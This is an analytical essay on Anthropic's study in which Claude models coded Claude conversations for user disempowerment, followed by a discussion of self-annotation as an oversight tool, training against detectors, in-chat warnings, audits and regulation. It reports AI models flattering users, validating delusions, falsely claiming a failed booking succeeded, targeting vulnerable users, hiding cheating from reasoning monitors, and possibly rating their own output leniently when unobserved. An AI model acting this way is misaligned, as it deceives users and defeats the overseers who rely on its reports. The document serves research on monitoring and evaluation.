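The researchers drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from consumer traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, screened them and kept 110,233, or 7.35 percent. It removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then assigned each remaining conversation a level on each of the seven codes, and looked for actualised distortion where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe.

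The last stages used Clio, a tool that Tamkin and colleagues built and Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Opus wrote a description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation. Software converted the descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and used these to group the descriptions into clusters. A model then summarised each cluster. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how someone might extract private information from Clio, describes the tool's safeguards. The model that writes the descriptions leaves out identifying details, the system drops clusters with too few conversations or users, and another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5.

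The researchers also had Opus code the cluster summaries and used the size of each cluster to estimate how common different behaviours were. In these estimates, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism of reality distortion, and outright fabrication was rare. Such rankings should be treated cautiously because, as Anthropic warned in later guidance, two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the prompts slightly favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour. Clio's published accuracy figures also concern conversation topics, not judgments about the model's conduct. The study's headline rates avoid the problems with clustering because Opus coded each conversation separately.

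### The reported rates

The table gives approximate rates from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it.

| Code | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
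| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Actualised reality distortion appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations and actualised action distortion in 0.018 percent. The researchers found no actualised value judgment distortion.

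About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with about 5 percent on health and under 1 percent on software development.

The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Their confidence intervals are narrow (0.045 to 0.052 percent for actualised reality distortion), but they cover only sampling error, which is small with 1.5 million conversations. Errors in how Claude coded the conversations could be much larger.

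### What the 50 validation conversations can rule out

To validate the codes, the researchers took English-language conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They used early versions of the classifiers to select a mix of severity levels, with extra conversations from those classified as severe. One person coded 50 conversations on all seven codes, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched 74.29 percent of these ratings exactly and was within one level on 96.29 percent.

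The second figure, agreement within one level, is a weak test. An annotator that always answered "mild" would be within one level of any human rating of none, mild or moderate, and would fail only on severe cases. If 10 percent of the human ratings were severe, it would score 90 percent without reading the conversations. The study does not report how many of the human ratings were severe.

Measuring agreement within one level also ignores confusion between moderate and severe, the error that most affects the headline rate. Opus coded about 6,000 conversations as moderate for reality distortion potential. If that many really are moderate and an annotator calls one in ten of them severe, this adds 600 false severe cases, more than half of the 1,140 the study reports.

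Using a single labeller also makes it impossible to measure how well two people would have agreed. The 350 ratings include only 50 for each code, so an exact match rate of 75 percent on one code has a margin of error of about 12 points.

Even a perfect result on 50 conversations would leave a lot of room for false alarms. Suppose that none of the 50 contained severe reality distortion, that they were a random sample of the screened-in conversations, and that Opus flagged none of them as severe. The highest false-positive rate $f$ consistent with this result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

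$$(1 - f)^{50} = 0.05$$

which gives about 6 percent. Applied to the 110,233 screened-in conversations, that is about 6,600 false alarms, or 0.44 percent of all traffic. This is nearly six times the reported severe rate.

The real sample must have contained fewer harmless conversations than this ideal one, which weakens the test, but they were probably harder than average, which strengthens it.

Opus flagged only about 1,140 conversations for severe reality distortion, so it cannot have raised 6,600 false alarms. Its false-positive rate was at most about 1 percent of the screened-in conversations, and it would be that high only if every flag were wrong. That is implausible, because the cluster summaries describe long conversations in which Claude agreed with users that they were prophets or targets of surveillance, although Claude wrote the summaries too. The published validation does not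 show whether 90 percent of the flags are correct or only 40 percent. If people read 200 flagged conversations from the feedback data, they could estimate that share to within about seven percentage points, at least for feedback conversations.

Authority projection shows how a small validation set can miss a serious problem. It was among the codes with the highest exact agreement, but reversed roles, such as users making Claude call them master, were the second most common pattern in the 539 conversations coded as moderate or severe. Under the codebook's explicit instructions, Opus should have coded such cases as "none". The codebook also lists "master" as a warning sign of severe authority projection, so Opus could have flagged conversations for containing the word, regardless of who used it. This may help explain why authority projection was the only code in the table for which severe was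 more common than moderate.

### Losses at the screen and the codes for actual harm

The researchers tested the Haiku screen on 5,000 feedback conversations, which Opus also coded in full. The screen removed 12 percent of the conversations in which Opus found moderate or severe potential or a moderate or severe amplifying factor. This figure does not include cases that both models missed.

Feedback conversations also differ from ordinary traffic. The screen removed 78 percent of them, compared with 93 percent of the main sample. Nobody coded the 1.39 million conversations it removed from the main sample, and they count as non-cases in the reported rates. If one in a thousand of them contained severe reality distortion, missed cases would outnumber reported ones.

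The codes for actualised distortion had even less validation. The researchers revised the prompts until Opus agreed with them on a handful of positive examples. They argue that false positives must be rare, because an annotator prone to them would have produced many spurious cases when scanning the larger dataset. That rules out a very high false-positive rate, but a lower rate could still account for many of the cases. Opus found about 720 cases of actualised reality distortion. If it looked for them only in the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for that distortion, a false-positive rate of 3 percent would account for about 200 of them. For action distortion, a rate of 1 percent would account for about half of the 270 cases.

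The researchers had no positive examples of actualised value judgment distortion, so finding no cases in the main sample may mean only that the code fails to detect them. They say this result is not evidence of absence, and they think all their rates of actualised distortion are probably underestimates.

### How much of this is self-annotation?

Opus 4.5 mostly coded replies written by other Claude models. It wrote the replies itself in 12.56 percent of the traffic, while Sonnet 4.5 wrote 62 percent, Haiku 4.5 wrote 22 percent, and older Claude models wrote the rest. These shares come from a separate sample of all traffic, and the mix among the screened-in conversations may differ.

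Claude also helped write the codebook. Sonnet 4.5 kept making up examples and asking a researcher to rate them until it judged that the boundaries between levels were clear. If Claude tends to overlook some kind of influence, it may have left that kind out of the examples as well as missing it in the transcripts. The prompts do at least refer to "the AI" and "the user", and don't tell Opus that it may have written the text.

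A lenient annotator would make the rates too low, especially for reality distortion, because its definition concerns what the AI says. The annotator would have less reason to overlook a user's vulnerability. Suppose Opus missed 30 percent of severe reality distortion and the screen removed another 12 percent. With no false alarms, the true rate would be about 0.12 percent, and it would no longer be true that severe cases occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. If half of the flags were also wrong, the true rate would be about 0.06 percent. The reversed authority cases show that Opus raises some false alarms, but the researchers do not report whether its codes were on average higher or lower than the human labeller's.

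The effect on trends depends on whether the leniency is constant. In more than 500,000 feedback conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Opus 4.5 coded all of these conversations. If it was equally lenient towards every Claude model, the direction of the measured trend would still be correct. If it was more lenient towards the models most closely related to it, the measured rise would be too small, because the newest models wrote the responses in the latest conversations. This bias could also explain part of the fall in actualised distortion at the end of the period, though those codes depend mainly on what users say.

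The trend could also have causes other than the annotator. The rise coincided with the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers considered it too gradual to attribute to those models alone. Users may also have become more open about personal problems. And as models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have sent less feedback about those mistakes, so a larger share of the feedback was about personal conversations.

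Comparisons between topics are more reliable than the absolute rates if the annotator misses the same share of cases in every topic. But it may miss a larger share in conversations about relationships, where excessive validation can look like kindness. That would make the gap with other topics look too small, while a bias toward flagging emotional conversations would make it look too large. The screen also removes purely technical conversations before Opus annotates them, so Opus has few chances to wrongly flag a conversation about software. Still, annotation errors probably don't explain all of the gap between 8 percent and less than 1 percent.

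### Approval ratings and the preference model

In the feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each type of distortion. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but below average when their value judgments or actions appeared to have been distorted. The researchers suggest that what users like in the moment may conflict with their long-term interests.

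The codebook may have produced part of this pattern. It lists user disagreement and questioning as signs of lower severity. Users who argue with Claude are probably less likely to give a thumbs-up, so this rule would keep some dissatisfied users out of the flagged group. The low approval for actualised distortion of values and actions is even less surprising, because those codes are meant to detect regret. The figure for values also relies on the code that the researchers could not test because they had no examples of it.

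A similar problem affects Anthropic's conclusion that users are not being passively manipulated but voluntarily hand over their judgment. The severe levels for value judgment and action distortion describe users who hand over their judgment, so conversations at those levels will nearly always show users seeking direction. A conversation in which a chatbot pushed its moral judgments on a reluctant user would be less likely to be rated severe. The wording of the codes can also create correlations between them. "I trust your judgment more than mine" counts towards severe value judgment distortion, and nearly the same sentence counts as authority projection, so the two codes would tend to rise together even if nothing else connected them.

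The researchers then tested whether training might reward these behaviours. A preference model scores responses by how likely people are to prefer them, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus classified the replies. From samples of increasing size, the researchers then selected the reply scored highest by a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

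If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, it should have picked them more often as it had more replies to choose from. The rate did not change substantially, so the preference model did not strongly encourage such replies on these prompts or reliably discourage them. The researchers found that Opus sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason. Such random errors would make the preference model look more neutral than it is, so the analysis could have missed a modest preference in either direction.

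### Openness, replies and later studies

The results suggest that the company was willing to ask unflattering questions. The researchers report that its preference model failed to discourage disempowerment and that the problem seemed to be growing. They also disclose the reversed authority cases, admit that summaries sometimes misrepresented the transcripts, and warn against treating the rates as precise. They published the full prompts, so other researchers can test the codes on different conversations.

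No one appears to have independently replicated the study yet. Sharma and colleagues presented it at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches the study's categories to teaching goals for AI users but does not test the codes. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on AI companies' reports about how people use their products: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real chatbot conversations.

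Anthropic has used Claude to code Claude conversations in other studies. One study covered about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. For that study, Anthropic revised its definitions using WildChat conversations until Claude and people agreed more than 80 percent of the time. Agreement on new data was probably lower, because Anthropic stopped revising the definitions once it met that target.

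In April 2026, Anthropic reported on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. Sonnet 4.5 labeled 9 percent of them sycophantic, with higher rates for conversations about relationships (25 percent) and spirituality (38 percent). People checked only a small subset of its labels, using feedback conversations. The high rate for relationships fits the earlier study, but both studies used Claude models as annotators, and these could share the same errors.

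The April study also raises a doubt about the earlier codebook. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where users pushed back, twice the rate in conversations without pushback. A user who argues Claude out of a balanced view may therefore be getting the validation that the January study was meant to detect. The January codebook includes a warning that pushback does not always protect a user, but an annotator that too readily treated pushback as protective would rate such conversations as less severe.

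According to Anthropic, the Stanford group that wrote its own questions about Claude conversations found that people usually direct the work and adapt what Claude produces. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports that the person leads and the AI assists in 72 percent of about 245,000 conversations. This does not contradict the January study, because someone can direct a conversation and still receive false confirmation of a belief. It is also not an independent check on the annotator, since Claude again did the coding.

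A more direct check would be to run the January prompts on WildChat with both Opus 4.5 and a model from another developer, and have several people code a sample that includes conversations neither model flagged. This would show how often Opus confuses moderate with severe, and whether people agree on the difference. It would not reproduce the 0.076 percent, because WildChat has different users and chatbots.

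## What self-coding can and cannot do for oversight

A developer could use self-annotation to supervise its chatbot. The chatbot's own model would mark manipulation and flattery in every conversation, and the developer would act on the results. The argument for this assumes that nobody else can read so many conversations, that people can measure the model's errors on samples, and that researchers can correct the totals for those errors.

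### Testing the argument

The claim about scale is mostly true. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs that Claude models had reached the internet during tests. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Reviewing those at two minutes each would take one person about 150 years of full-time work.

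Even a scan of this size can miss serious cases. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found that set while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in to a real company's systems. The larger scan then found all four known break-ins and no others as serious. But with only four known cases, that result is consistent with a recall as low as 47 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Flattery is probably harder to detect because it lacks the traces that break-ins leave, such as IP addresses.

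People can measure common kinds of influence by coding a random sample of conversations. If a chatbot flatters users in 9 percent of conversations, people can estimate that rate to within about 1.3 percentage points by coding 2,000 of them. Models are needed mainly for rare events, because if an event occurs in one conversation in 1,300, the same sample would probably contain only one or two cases. Even then, a rival's open-weight model can do the coding instead of the model that wrote the replies, since it can read just as many conversations.

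Measuring errors requires people who can read the conversations and agree about what they contain. Privacy rules often limit these readers to conversations that users have chosen to share, which may not be typical. Agreement is also difficult when influence is subtle. On DeepMind's borderline replies, experts and lay raters agreed no better than chance, so the judge's error rate on such replies depends on who rates them.

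If people accurately code a random sample of conversations, researchers can recover the right total even from a lenient annotator. But a developer may learn that its annotator missed 400 cases without learning which conversations they were, so it still can't help the people in them.

The argument therefore works best for influence that is common and easy to recognise, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious. It is weakest for rare, subtle manipulation, which people are least able to find without a model.

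### Objections and replies

Training could give the chatbot and its annotator the same blind spot. If a developer rewards a model for replies that people like, the model may learn both to flatter and to rate flattery as a good answer. The developer can add an annotator from another company and have people read some conversations that neither model flagged. But other companies also train on human approval, and people can be fooled too. In Anthropic's feedback data, conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs had a higher approval rate than average.

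A behavioural test avoids part of this problem. A researcher can send the chatbot the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a competitor's. If the chatbot calls the plan brilliant in one case and unworkable in the other, the difference shows that it can flatter, and nobody has to decide how much praise the plan deserved. The test doesn't show how often the chatbot flatters users in real conversations.

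Errors can also change whenever the developer updates a model. Testing a new annotator on stored human-coded conversations will show whether it applies the codebook differently, but those conversations contain no replies from a new chatbot, which may flatter in ways the annotator misses. People therefore have to code new conversations after each release. To find 100 cases of flattery at a rate of 9 percent, they would have to read about 1,100 random conversations, which would take about 37 hours at two minutes each. For an event that occurs once in 1,300 conversations, finding 100 cases would take more than two years of full-time work.

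A developer also has an interest in reporting a low number, even if its annotator is perfect. It can choose a high cut-off, leave out an awkward code or publish only the results it likes. Mistakes can also go unnoticed inside a company. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. That may well have been an innocent error, but outsiders could catch it only because they had access to the underlying material.

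Anthropic has published unflattering results about Claude, but outsiders still can't tell what a company has left out. A developer can reassure them by publishing its codes, prompts and cut-offs before it sees the results, and by letting someone else choose some of the questions.

A capable model might also be lenient on purpose when coding its own influence, and code honestly only when it recognised a test. Its measured accuracy would then be higher than its accuracy in ordinary use.

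### When the codes become a training signal

A developer that can detect flattery automatically will be tempted to train its chatbot to produce less of it. Anthropic already trains Claude partly on grades from a separate instance of Claude. Training a chatbot against a flattery detector can improve it, but can also teach it to flatter in ways the detector misses.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.

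The researchers also gave the model a mixture of users in therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2 percent of them would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from their descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving the others ordinary advice. If a real chatbot did this and people checked 500 random conversations, only about ten would involve one of these vulnerable users, so the chatbot would look almost entirely harmless.

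Williams and colleagues tried using model judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Later work showed related problems in larger models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept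 cheating but stopped writing down its intention. In OpenAI's confession experiment, a weak judge got worse at spotting miscounted sentences as the model trained against it.

None of these experiments trained a chatbot against codes for manipulation in real conversations, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose an annotator catches 90 percent of open manipulation and 20 percent of subtle manipulation, with no false positives, and the developer trains its chatbot to avoid being flagged.

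| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of open manipulation | 800 | 100 |
| Cases of subtle manipulation | 200 | 500 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 600 |
| Cases the annotator flags | 760 | 190 |
| Recall | 76% | 32% |

The number of flags falls by 75 percent, but manipulation falls by only 40 percent. If the developer corrected the new count with the old recall, it would report 250 cases instead of the actual 600. The training still helped, since there are 400 fewer cases. But the developer can no longer use the same annotator to measure the improvement unless people check its errors again. It should keep a second annotator and a set of human codes out of training entirely.

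### Choosing chats, following trends and comparing models

How accurate the codes must be depends on how the developer uses them. Choosing conversations for people to read requires the least accuracy. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 encourages a delusion, and 5 percent of the annotator's flags are correct. A reviewer who reads 100 flagged conversations will find about five cases, while one who reads 100 random conversations will probably find none.

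False positives waste reviewers' time, and the developer can measure them by having people read a few hundred flagged conversations. Misses matter if the developer assumes that the flagged conversations include every serious case, so reviewers should also read some unflagged ones.

A developer can track a trend with an annotator that makes large errors, as long as the error rates stay constant over time. If a chatbot flatters users in 10 percent of conversations throughout the year but the annotator's recall falls from 80 to 60 percent, the reported rate falls from 8 to 6 percent, which looks like a 25 percent improvement. The developer should keep the annotator, prompt and codebook fixed, and have people code a random sample from each period without knowing the dates. When it has to replace the annotator, it should run the old and new ones on the same conversations for a while. It should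 also check whether users are asking about different things.

A comparison between models is biased if the annotator misses more of one model's influence than another's, so people have to measure its errors separately for each model, on roughly 100 confirmed cases. Even with accurate codes, the comparison isn't fair if different people use the two models. People may choose a larger model for serious personal problems and a smaller one for quick questions, which gives the larger model more chances to flatter them. A developer can avoid this by randomly assigning users to its own models. To compare its chatbot with a rival's, it would usually have to send both the same test conversations, because it doesn't have the rival's logs.

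### Warning users during a chat

A more ambitious use is to warn people while a chatbot is manipulating them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that does this. After the chatbot's third reply, users see a notice that it could be manipulative. Tags under individual replies show whether the pressure is emotional, cognitive or social. Users can open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve.

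In the experiment, 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. Participants rated how true they thought a related statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved towards the chatbot's aim by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78 percent reduction.

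DISARM took the tags for its warnings from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, not from a model reading the conversation. In each plan, the chatbot chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim. This is an unusually easy case of self-report, because the researchers had told the chatbot to choose its tactics from a list. A chatbot that habitually flatters people would have no such plan to disclose.

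The researchers also had an LLM classify 100 replies from the text alone. Its agreement with two human annotators was low (kappa of 0.010 to 0.106), compared with 0.352 to 0.486 between the two humans. They abandoned this approach, so the 78 percent reduction shows what accurate warnings might achieve rather than what a current annotator could.

Even the benefit of accurate tags is uncertain. Every participant spoke to a manipulative chatbot, so anyone would have been right to distrust everything it wrote. The opening notice alone, or tags placed at random, might have worked nearly as well as accurate tags. Smith and colleagues did not test the parts of the interface separately or include a group that received warnings about an honest chatbot.

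False warnings could be common. Suppose 1.9 percent of a chatbot's replies contain a manipulative cue, as in DeepMind's test without a hidden goal, and an annotator catches 80 percent of those replies and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. In 1,000 replies, it would give 15 correct warnings and 49 false ones. In a conversation of 20 replies with no manipulative cues, a user would have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one false warning, if the errors were independent.

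These warnings could make people reject good advice. In the DISARM experiment, participants who saw the warnings rated the chatbot's intentions at 3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02 for the others. Their belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind also fell further. This distrust was a reasonable response to a manipulative chatbot, but it would be harmful if the warnings were wrong.

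A developer would need a trial that includes honest chatbots and uses the annotator it plans to deploy. The trial should measure how often people reject good advice as well as how often they resist bad advice. If the chatbot's own model supplies the warnings, it should read the replies in a new context to reduce self-attribution bias. Participants should also be able to leave the conversation. Smith and colleagues required at least seven messages, and they worry that an interface with warnings could become a "protective honeypot" that makes people feel safe continuing to talk to a manipulative chatbot.

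### Assuring outsiders that harm is rare

The most demanding use of self-coding is to convince people outside the company that its chatbot rarely harms anyone. Harms that the annotator misses matter most for this purpose, so the evidence has to include conversations that it did not flag.

If auditors read 3,000 random conversations and find no case, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they would have to read 30,000. These figures assume the auditors recognise every case. If they overlook 30 percent, finding none in 3,000 conversations shows only that the rate is below about one in 700. Auditors should also choose the sample themselves, since a developer could otherwise leave out the products or users with the most problems.

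Outsiders already check some of the claims that developers make about their own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their review covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, but not influence on users.

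Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's self-assessment partly used its own model, since its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

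The reviewers had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples missing from the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

In a similar review of influence on users, a developer could not point to its chatbot's limited capabilities for reassurance, because a chatbot with a hidden goal already changed people's beliefs more often than written arguments did in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments. The developer would have to show that its chatbot rarely tries to manipulate people or that its safeguards work. METR found Anthropic's evidence on such points much less convincing than its evidence of limited capabilities.

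Reviewers with more access can reach a less reassuring conclusion. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR saw extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public could not see much of the basis for METR's conclusions about Anthropic's research. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

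Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's willingness to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown, but Anthropic still controls METR's access.

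Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and companies don't make standardised claims that auditors could check. Influence on users is easier to study in one respect, since the conversations have already happened, but auditors would still need definitions that trained people can apply consistently.

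Auditors would also need to read private conversations. A developer could ask a random sample of users for permission, but those who refuse may have the most personal conversations. Auditors should report how many people refused and, if possible, compare the topics of their conversations with those of the people who agreed.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans some harmful forms of manipulation. It also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks with large-scale effects. Providers can do this work themselves, because the Act does not require an independent auditor. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

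The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must assess, and it calls for independent external evaluations, with some exceptions. But its description of harmful manipulation focuses on large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. A chatbot that praises one user's hopeless business plan would probably fall outside that description, although the same behavior across millions of users might not.

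Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits would help oversee self-coding only if they covered influence on users as well as catastrophic risks. The European rules do not require developers to measure how often their chatbots manipulate people in real conversations, so a company could comply with laboratory tests and never have an outsider check its annotator.
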